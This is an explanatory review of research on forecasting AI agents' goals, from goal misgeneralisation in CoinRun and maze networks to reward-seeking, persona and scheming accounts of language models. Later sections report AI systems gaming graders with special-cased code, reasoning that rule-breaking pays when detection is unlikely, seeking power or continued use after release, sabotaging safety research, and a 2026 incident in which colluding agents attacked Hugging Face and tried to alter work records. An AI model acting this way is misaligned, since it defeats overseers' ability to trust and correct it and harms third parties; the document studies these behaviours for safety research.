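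Even knowing an agent's goal may not be enough to predict its actions. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) gives the example of a medical system that chooses between two treatments. Treatment 1 succeeds for 60% of patients and treatment 0 for 40%. The system then has to treat patients who also take a drug that holds their blood pressure at a level that 40% of the earlier patients had.

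Bellot and colleagues construct two models of the disease that fit all the earlier results. Under the first, treatment 1 would now succeed for 80% of patients and treatment 0 for 20%. Under the second, treatment 1 would succeed for 40% and treatment 0 for 80%. A system that perfectly maximises success would choose treatment 1 if it had learned the first model and treatment 0 if it had learned the second, and we can't tell from its past behaviour which one it learned.

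The earlier results do set limits. The smallest possible lead of treatment 1 over treatment 0 is

P(that blood pressure and success, under 1) + P(that blood pressure and failure, under 0) − 1

Here treatment 1's smallest possible lead is 0.4 + 0.2 − 1 = −0.4 and its largest is 0.8, so we can't rule out either choice. If the two probabilities had been 0.8 and 0.7, treatment 1 would lead by at least 0.5, and we could predict that the system would choose it. But that would require the new blood pressure to have been common already, so the forecast is safest in situations that are already familiar.

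### CoinRun and the wrong goal

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) tested a larger version of the moved-coin example in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained agents on CoinRun, a video game in which the player crosses levels full of enemies and obstacles. Only the coin earned a reward, and during training it was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers put the coin in random places, the agents still crossed the levels skilfully but generally ignored it and ran to the end.

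They call this *goal misgeneralisation*, meaning that the agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but pursues a goal other than the one that training rewarded. The agent's competence could not reveal the problem in advance, because the coin was always at the end of the level in training, so both goals required the same skills and earned the same reward. Testing it on thousands of new levels with the coin at the end would have provided more evidence of its skill but none about which goal it had learned.

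Even after the coin is moved, the number of coins an agent collects is a poor guide to whether it is seeking them. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that an agent trained in the usual way got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. An agent running to the end of the level picks up many coins because they are in its path, and the paper suggests that the first agent's small advantage may come from avoiding monsters and lava better.

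Predicting that an agent would seek the coin was more accurate when its training was more varied. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in 2% of training levels greatly reduced how often agents missed it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with coins spread over the last 20% of each level went on to collect them anywhere. To predict which goal an agent has learned, it therefore helps to know which possible goals required different actions during training, even if only occasionally.

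### A maze network with mixed aims

So far we have assumed that an agent has one goal. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, studied a network that Langosco's team had trained to find cheese in mazes. In training, the cheese was always in the 5-by-5 region at the top right. When the cheese was elsewhere, the network went to it in some mazes and towards the top-right corner in others.

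The researchers collected about 5,000 mazes in which the paths to the cheese and the corner separated at a fork. Always predicting "cheese" would have been right 71.4% of the time. A simple statistical model was right 82.4% of the time using three distances: from the cheese to the corner, from the fork to the cheese in a straight line, and from the fork to the cheese along the path. Even after they controlled for path length, the network was more likely to pursue cheese that was closer in a straight line. Knowing what strengthens each goal therefore lets a forecaster predict some changes in behaviour that they would miss by assuming the network has one fixed goal.

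Mini and colleagues then found 11 channels in the network that tracked the cheese. They replaced the activity of these channels with activity from another maze. This changed the network's preferred move at the fork in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place.

Raising just one of the 32,768 activations in that layer often made the network head for the corresponding part of the maze. But some locations were hard to target, and moving the cheese itself worked better than editing all 11 channels, which suggests that the network also tracked the cheese in other ways. The channels are still a much better basis for predicting the network's route than a probe reading alone, because changing them changed the route.

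A language-model agent can also have a clear main goal and still respond to something irrelevant. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-OSS-20B in grid worlds. When the agent needed a key to open a door, it succeeded every time. When the researchers removed the door, it still reached the goal in 98.9% of attempts but picked up the useless key in 17%. Of its wasted moves, 75% went towards the key. The main goal alone predicts this agent's destination better than its route.

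### Forecasting from training history

In the blocked grid, the reward history seemed a poor guide because we assumed that the agent would repeat a move. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) instead used training history to predict what agents would pursue. They trained 298 agents to reach coloured shapes in mazes, and some learned a second target after the first. They then tested which object each agent preferred in 276 pairs.

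Their forecasting method draws on psychological models of associative learning. It gives each colour and shape a value, adds these to get an object's value, and raises the values of the features that training rewards. We can simplify the calculation by assuming that the values of all features are learned at the same rate and that training continues until the target is worth 4.

| Training | Red | Cross | Diamond | Value of red cross | Value of red diamond |
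|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| Then red diamond | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 | 4 |
| Red diamond only | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |

The red diamond is already worth 2 when the second stage begins, because it is red, so training adds only 1 to "red" and 1 to "diamond". "Cross" keeps its value. Under the exponential rule from the grid, the agent chooses its old target over its latest one 73% of the time. An agent trained only on the red diamond would choose the red diamond 88% of the time.

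The full method also allows features to differ in learning speed and to affect one another. After Brown and Young fitted it to agents trained on one target, it successfully predicted the preferences of agents trained on two. As in the simplified example, early goals persisted, and old values slowed the growth of new ones. But a version that ignored training order predicted almost as well, so order explained only a small part of the differences.

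These results partly support Bugallo's view that reward history can predict behaviour without an account of the network's structure. But predicting from reward history also requires tests on similar agents to estimate how quickly each feature gains value, and that rate seems to vary between set-ups. Shape usually mattered more than colour to Brown and Young's agents, while an agent that Langosco and colleagues had trained to reach a yellow line later chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. Brown and Young trained only one agent on each history, so they couldn't measure how much agents with identical histories differ.

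Predicting that an agent will repeat its behaviour works better than inferring its goals when the agent follows a routine. *Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (2025) infers a short program from an agent's moves. In one test, its method observed scripted agents for 20 steps, then predicted their next ten moves in a different environment. Its predictions were less accurate than in the original environment, but still more accurate than those of a method that inferred goals, which is unsurprising because an agent that patrols anticlockwise has no destination to infer.

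### Reading a plan or running a copy

In *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Chung, Niekum and Krueger (2024) made an early comparison of forecasts based on internal states. They trained four kinds of agent on Sokoban and used a separate network to predict each agent's next five moves.

| Agent | How it chooses moves | What the predictor could read |
|---|---|---|
| MuZero | Built-in search with a learned model | The line of play its search tried most |
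| Thinker | Learned use of a world model | All the lines it simulated |
| The design by Guez and colleagues | No built-in search, but signs of planning | Its memory at every tick |
| IMPALA | A model-free network without signs of planning | A late layer of the network |

A prediction counted as correct only if all five moves were right. For MuZero, access to the plan raised accuracy from 40% to 87%. If errors were independent, accuracy per move would have risen from about 83% to 97%. Thinker's plans helped about as much. For the other two agents, reading the internal state improved accuracy only moderately.

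Chung and colleagues also ran a copy of each of those two agents in a learned simulation of the game. This predicted their moves even better than plans had predicted those of MuZero and Thinker, because the simulation was almost perfect. The forecaster needed only a copy of the agent's policy and an accurate simulation of the game, without any account of the agent's habits, goals or plans.

The researchers then made the learned models worse by shrinking them, causing a quarter of the agent's moves to fail at random, or displaying the player up to one step from its real position. Predictions of moves generally lost less accuracy when they were based on plans than on simulation. A poor simulation can show the agent boards unlike any it saw in training, and the agent may behave differently on them. Neither method was consistently better at predicting whether the player would enter a randomly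 chosen square.

In 2024 it was unclear whether the network designed by Guez and colleagues lacked a readable plan or had one that the predictor failed to use. A year later, Bush and colleagues found plans that may explain the difficulty. They also trained probes to read the network's move one to ten steps ahead, but these did only slightly better than probes that read the board. The network stores directions by square, not as a timed list of moves, and it is often unclear which of several planned paths it will follow first. A network can therefore use a plan that is hard to turn into a forecast of, for example, its fifth move.

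Kortukov, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) later applied internal forecasts to language models that write out their reasoning, in *Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering*. They stopped four models after each sentence and generated ten endings from each stopping point. They trained probes to predict how often the endings would show a particular behaviour, such as complying with a harmful request. In 64% to 91% of cases, depending on the model and behaviour, the probes correctly predicted whether the behaviour was more likely than not. Probes trained to recognise the same behaviour in finished answers were much worse at forecasting it.

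The researchers also used the forecasting probes to choose among possible next sentences, which changed what the models eventually did. This makes the probes useful, but it doesn't show that the models rely on the activations the probes read, because each chosen sentence also changed the text the model continued from.

In CoinRun, a forecast based on an agent's internal value estimates would have been wrong. Langosco and colleagues' agent had a policy that chose moves and a critic that estimated the value of positions. The critic gave its highest values to positions beside the wall at the end of a level, so a forecaster who relied on it would have expected the agent to stop there. When the researchers let the agent pass through the wall, it kept going right all 114 times it got that far. Training used the critic's estimates to adjust the policy, but the policy did not use them to choose moves.

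## What reward training implies about the aims of language-model agents

The agents in CoinRun earned reward only for reaching the coin, yet they learned to run to the end of the level. They were unlikely to learn to seek reward itself, because nothing on the screen represented it. A language model has read about rewards, graders and training runs, so it could learn to seek reward. If it does, we should expect it to abandon the task whenever it finds an easier way to get reward.

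### Reward as a cause and reward as an aim

Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that we shouldn't expect reward training to produce reward optimisers by default. He calls an agent a reward optimiser if it reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task to completing the task without getting reward.

Suppose a person trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press makes the robot more likely to notice rubbish, grab it and carry it to the bin. Thoughts about the button played no part in this behaviour, so the training did not strengthen them. If the robot later learns what the button does, it has no obvious reason to press it. It may even have a reason not to, because pressing it would train the robot to press the button instead of collecting rubbish.

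An early version of the robot might think "putting this away will earn reward", and training would then strengthen that thought. Turner asks why this is any more likely than the thought "putting this away will make the wall blue" in a room with blue walls. He also argues that training can keep whatever earns reward without producing an agent that wants reward, because it equally favours aiming for anything that always accompanies reward, as reaching the end of the level did in CoinRun. Similarly, evolution selected people for passing on their genes, but few people make that their aim.

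Some reinforcement-learning methods provably converge on the policy that earns the most reward. Turner considers these proofs irrelevant to capable agents in the real world, because they require an agent to explore far more than it safely could.

These arguments show that reward-seeking isn't inevitable, but it could still be common. Turner accepts that reward can become an aim, and expects intelligent agents to care about it to some extent. In November 2022 he withdrew the essay's general claim that reward strengthens the computations that preceded it. A policy-gradient update makes an action more probable by changing whichever weights affect it most, and these may not be part of the computation that produced the action. In September 2023 he added that the essay is about model-free policy-gradient methods.

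That restriction excludes agents that, like MuZero, search for actions with high predicted reward. On the six-square grid, the model-based agent went straight to the goal's new location once its model included that location. It would go to a reward button in the same way, even if it had never pressed one. A defender of Turner's view can reply that such an agent pursues only the reward it predicts, and its model may not predict any reward for a button it has never encountered.

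Developers usually train language models with policy gradients, so Turner's argument partly applies to them. His comparison with the blue wall is much weaker for these models, because coding prompts often mention tests and a base model has learned from text that programmers try to pass them. Thoughts about what a grader will accept can therefore occur from the start, and training can strengthen them. Turner wrote that he had not yet analysed the effect of pretraining. He also thought a broad range of tasks might favour thinking about reward, because a thought about reward can help with both solving mazes and writing sonnets, unlike a thought about mazes.

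### Several aims that fit one training record

In 2025, Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research proposed the *behavioural selection model*. It predicts which aims survive training by asking which of them cause actions that training reinforces. Their example is a coding agent that earns reward for passing tests and for a good score from a reward model, a network that rates its code. The agent's actions have a chain of effects:

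code → passed tests and a good rating → reward → influence over what the released model does → whatever that influence makes possible

An agent could aim for any link in this chain. Suppose its task is to write a function that returns the number of days in a year, and a faulty test expects 366 for 1900, which was not a leap year. A correct program fails the test and earns only its rating, say 0.9. A program with a special case for 1900 earns 1 for passing and a rating of 0.8, for a total of 1.8.

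An agent that wants reward will write the special case. An agent that wants power after its release will too, because it expects training to change or replace it if it scores badly. An agent with a mixture of narrower drives, such as making tests pass and making code look tidy, will also write the special case. An agent that wants to do what the user wants will write the correct program, assuming that the user wants correct answers.

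We can model the competition between these aims with the selection rule used earlier for the careful method and the shortcut, replacing the success rate with average reward. Suppose one task in ten has a faulty test, and on the other nine every agent passes with a rating of 0.9, for a total reward of 1.9. Across all tasks, the agent that serves the user then averages 1.80 and the other agents average 1.89.

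| What the agent wants | Share at the start | After 50 rounds | After 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the user wants | 70% | 17% | 2% |
| Reward | 10% | 28% | 33% |
| Power after release | 10% | 28% | 33% |
| Passed tests and tidy code | 10% | 28% | 33% |

The reward eventually removes the aim we wanted but leaves the other three in their starting proportions, because all three produce the same code. In a real network, aims can mix and change, so the percentages only illustrate the principle.

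Mallen's *Fitness-Seekers*, from Redwood Research, suggests that training may strengthen a desire for reward more often than a drive that is useful only for coding, because wanting reward is simple and applies to every task. An agent that wants power needs the further thought that it should seek reward only while this serves its plan. If that thought never changes the agent's behaviour during training, the thought may fade, leaving an agent that just seeks reward. Mallen presents these as possibilities and doesn't claim to know which aims will emerge.

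The agents behave differently once training ends. Mallen describes an "honest test", in which developers let an agent control its own training on an isolated computer. The agent can set its reward to the maximum, but the developers truthfully tell it that they may not release it if it does.

| Situation | Wants reward | Wants power after release | Wants passed tests and tidy code |
|---|---|---|---|
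| Training with a faulty test | Writes the special case | Writes the special case | Writes the special case |
| Honest test | Takes the reward | Declines, to secure its release | No clear forecast |
| Real work with no grader | May act as though a grader were present | Cooperates until it can gain lasting power | Writes tidy code |

A reward-seeker may not believe the offer, though, because developers could interrupt it and train it to behave differently. Repeatedly training against the behaviour could teach it to distrust such offers. That training could also favour what Mallen calls an influence-seeker, an agent that wants to remain in use for its own sake and gives up immediate reward when necessary. Test results would then improve while the agent's aims became harder to detect.

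### Agents that reconsider their aims

The behavioural selection model leaves out reflection, and in 2026 Mallen wrote that he wished he had made this clearer. An agent may think about what it wants and change its mind, and Mallen thinks this may affect its aims more than selection does. He also expects agents to influence one another's aims as they get better at communicating and remembering.

Training selects agents for the actions they take during training. If an agent works on a job for several days before it first considers what it should ultimately want, its training may have included nothing comparable. Two agents could leave training with the same aims and then reach different conclusions because they read different messages.

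Mallen thinks reflection may undermine an agent's desire for reward. An agent that cares only about its current score has little reason to make sure it still cares about its score later, while an agent with even a weak long-term aim has reason to preserve that aim. It also becomes unclear what maximising reward means once an agent can set its reward to any number. Turner expects reflection to work against reward-seeking because an agent that already cares about tidying rooms would refuse to retrain itself to care about a button. These arguments don't show that the agent's eventual aims would be good.

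To predict such an agent's behaviour, we would need to know both which aims training rewarded and how the agent reasons about its aims. Researchers could give copies of an agent different opportunities to reflect, then test whether the copies later make different choices.

### Forecasting from a character

In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue that a language model learns to simulate many characters, or personas, before reward training. It learns this because predicting stories, speeches and forum posts requires modelling the people who appear in them or wrote them. They argue that later training selects and refines one of these personas, the Assistant, and that we can predict much of a chatbot's behaviour from the Assistant's traits.

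On this account, we can predict what a model will learn from an example by asking what kind of person would respond that way. Suppose the model initially gives a 98% probability to the Assistant being conscientious and 2% to its being malicious. A conscientious programmer inserts a security flaw without being asked 1% of the time, and a malicious one 50% of the time. After one example of such a flaw, Bayes' rule gives

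P(malicious) = 0.02 × 0.50 / (0.02 × 0.50 + 0.98 × 0.01) ≈ 0.51

Suppose the user asks for a flawed program, perhaps for a lesson, and both characters comply 90% of the time. The example then gives no evidence about character, and the probability stays at 2%. These numbers are invented, but the pattern matches experiments that Marks and colleagues describe. Training models to write insecure code led them to express a wish to harm people, but adding an explicit request for insecure code to the training prompts largely prevented this.

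Researchers studying the effect in GPT-4o found a feature inside the network that strongly controlled the harmful behaviour and was also active on quotations from morally dubious characters in ordinary text. This suggests that the training strengthened a kind of character the model could already represent.

Marks and colleagues do not know how completely the Assistant's character explains a model's behaviour. They give the example of a model trained to keep users engaged, which might learn to switch characters whenever a user seems bored. The system as a whole would then pursue engagement even if none of its characters wanted it.

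They also report a result that doesn't fit a simple separation between the model and its character, because the Assistant's preferences affected words that were supposed to come from the user. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to continue a user's message in which a coin toss would decide between a task it tended to prefer and a harmful one. It chose the side leading to the preferred task 88% of the time and the other side 1% of the time. Its base model usually gave the two sides about equal probability.

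More reward training might make the account less accurate. AlphaZero had no human characters to learn from, so reward can produce goal-directed behaviour without them. Marks and colleagues say their account did not seem to become less useful during 2025, when developers greatly increased later training, but this is based on their impression rather than a measurement. All three work at Anthropic, and many of their examples come from its models.

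### Rewards that depend only on visible behaviour

Steven Byrnes, a researcher who studies brain-like AI, gives a more pessimistic forecast in *“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming* (2025). He calls a reward behaviourist if it depends only on an agent's visible actions and the state of the world, not on its thoughts. Such a reward can punish only the lies that the grader detects, so it matches the rule "don't get caught lying" more closely than "don't lie".

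Suppose an agent gains 2 points when it breaks a rule undetected and loses 10 when someone catches it. Following the rule earns 0.

| Chance of getting caught | Average result of breaking the rule |
|---|---|
| 90% | 0.1 × 2 − 0.9 × 10 = −8.8 |
| 5% | 0.95 × 2 − 0.05 × 10 = +1.4 |

An agent that can distinguish these situations earns the most reward by following the rule in one and breaking it in the other. Better monitoring reduces the number of opportunities to gain by breaking the rule, but with these rewards, the agent still gains by breaking it whenever the chance of getting caught is below one in six.

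Byrnes rejects the idea that training will favour honesty because honesty is a simpler rule. MuZero can learn that Pac-Man should avoid ghosts except when they turn blue, so a more capable agent could learn to obey rules except when nobody can check. He also doubts that planting opportunities to cheat will remove an agent's wish to cheat. A prisoner caught escaping several times may learn which escapes fail without losing the desire to leave.

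The argument is mainly about future agents that plan with a learned model and get most of their ability from reinforcement learning. For such an agent, getting away with something could become an aim that it pursues in entirely new ways. Byrnes expects it to "scheme", meaning to cooperate while looking for opportunities to do serious harm. He doesn't need to assume that it wants reward, because secret outside help would be useful whether it wanted to write a great paper or increase its own reward.

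Byrnes acknowledges that the argument is weaker for current language models, which learn most of their abilities from text and whose reward training usually involves short tasks. He thinks the good behaviour they learned from text could gradually disappear as developers use more RLVR. Even for planners, he has shown that concealment earns more reward than honesty when monitoring is imperfect, but not that every agent will discover this and generalise from it. He admits that a training run may miss a strategy that would have earned more reward.

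### A model that learned to cheat

In a study published in November 2025, Anthropic tested what models learn from *reward hacking*, earning reward by exploiting flaws in how a task is scored. According to Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, training Claude to cheat on coding tasks also made it sabotage safety research and express a desire for world domination. The desire for world domination disappeared when the researchers explicitly asked Claude to cheat during training.

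The spread from cheating to talk of world domination favours the persona account. A narrow drive to pass tests gives a model no reason for such talk, but a character who cheats might be malicious in other ways. The result doesn't fit Byrnes's forecast well either, because an agent hiding a wish for power would not announce it. Turner's argument is compatible with the result but doesn't predict it, since it leaves open what else will change when training strengthens cheating.

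The success of the explicit request is less decisive, because both the persona account and the behavioural selection model can explain it. The persona account explains it in the same way as the example of the requested security flaw. On the behavioural selection model, an agent that wants to do what the user asks can now cheat and earn full reward. In the coding example, such an agent would earn 1.89 on average, like the others, and its share would stay at 70%. Researchers could separate the explanations by comparing requests that lead to equal rewards but imply different things about the Assistant's character. For example, one request might present the cheating as a test of the grader, and another as a way to deceive a customer.

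*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) tests the aim more directly. The study trained models on invented documents that changed their beliefs about what a grader preferred, then measured whether they sided with the grader when its preferences conflicted with what users or developers wanted. Versions of OpenAI's o3 saved later in reward training were generally more inclined to side with the grader. A version of GPT-OSS-120B trained to hack rewards shifted towards the grader's preferences by 86% on average, compared with 33% for the unmodified model.

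This counts against explaining these models only by narrow coding drives, because a fixed habit of writing special cases wouldn't depend on what the model believes the grader wants. It is also a reason not to extend Turner's expectations to language models without further testing. But an agent that wants reward and one that needs reward to gain power would both side with the grader, and a character eager to please examiners might do the same. The o3 versions had no safety training, so the experiment doesn't show how often a released model behaves this way.

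### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work separately on computer-security tasks began exchanging messages, and about 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI allowed two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research to examine the agents' messages and reasoning.

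Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, conclude that the agents seemed mainly to want to understand how the scorer worked, rather than to steal answers. Many had tasks they could not complete in the permitted way. They had found another way to get the required answers, but believed that the scorer would inspect their work and reject those answers. OpenAI's scorer made no such check, so the agents could have earned full marks by submitting what they had.

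The agents' behaviour makes more sense as an attempt to satisfy the scorer they imagined. A forecaster who knew only the real scoring rule would have expected them to submit their answers and stop. The behaviour fits an agent that wants a high score or, more narrowly, one that wants its answers accepted. It fits poorly with an agent that only wants to do the assigned task, since that agent should have reported that the task was impossible.

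Some agents risked failing their own tasks to get information for the group, which an agent that cares only about its own score would not normally do. But other agents sometimes recruited agents that were almost out of time or unlikely to pass, and these may have had little to lose. Wijk and colleagues also found that agents were generally inclined to help each other. The persona account could explain this as the behaviour of a loyal colleague, and the selection account could explain it as a result of training, because OpenAI had rewarded cooperation between agents in some settings.

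That explanation is based on one researcher's remark that developers had trained the agents to collaborate in certain cases, and investigating it was outside the agreed scope.

The agents knew that the attack was outside their task and unethical, but took part anyway. A conscientious Assistant would have refused. Supporters of the persona account can say that the agents were simulating a different character, but if they choose the character only after seeing the behaviour, the account can explain almost anything. To predict the behaviour, they would have to identify the character beforehand.

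Byrnes is right that agents may try to make forbidden behaviour look acceptable to whatever judges it. The investigators found that agents wanted to alter records of their work, but in the cases they saw, this was to fool the automated scorer, not people. This gives little support to the claim that the agents had a hidden long-term plan to gain power. An agent protecting its chances of release would also have had good reason to avoid such a conspicuous attack. Still, the investigation did not cover whether the agents would have done something more harmful in other circumstances.

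The incident also shows why selection in training may not be enough to predict what groups of agents do. During the attack, over 90% of the agents active on the message board joined in, many soon after discovering it. Messages from other agents had changed what they were working on, whether or not those messages also changed their ultimate aims.

The evidence about the agents' motives comes largely from their written reasoning, which can be an unreliable guide. The investigators also used GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse most of the material, although it was one of the models involved and made errors that they were sometimes slow to notice. About 95% of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. The investigators did not study how training had produced the behaviour.

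A monitoring experiment could distinguish between some of the remaining explanations. Researchers could show one copy of the model a record of another copy cheating, and reward the first copy for accurate reports. Redwood Research expects an agent that wants only its own reward to report the cheating, as long as the agent thinks the researchers could verify the report. An agent that puts loyalty to other agents above its own score would have a reason not to report it.
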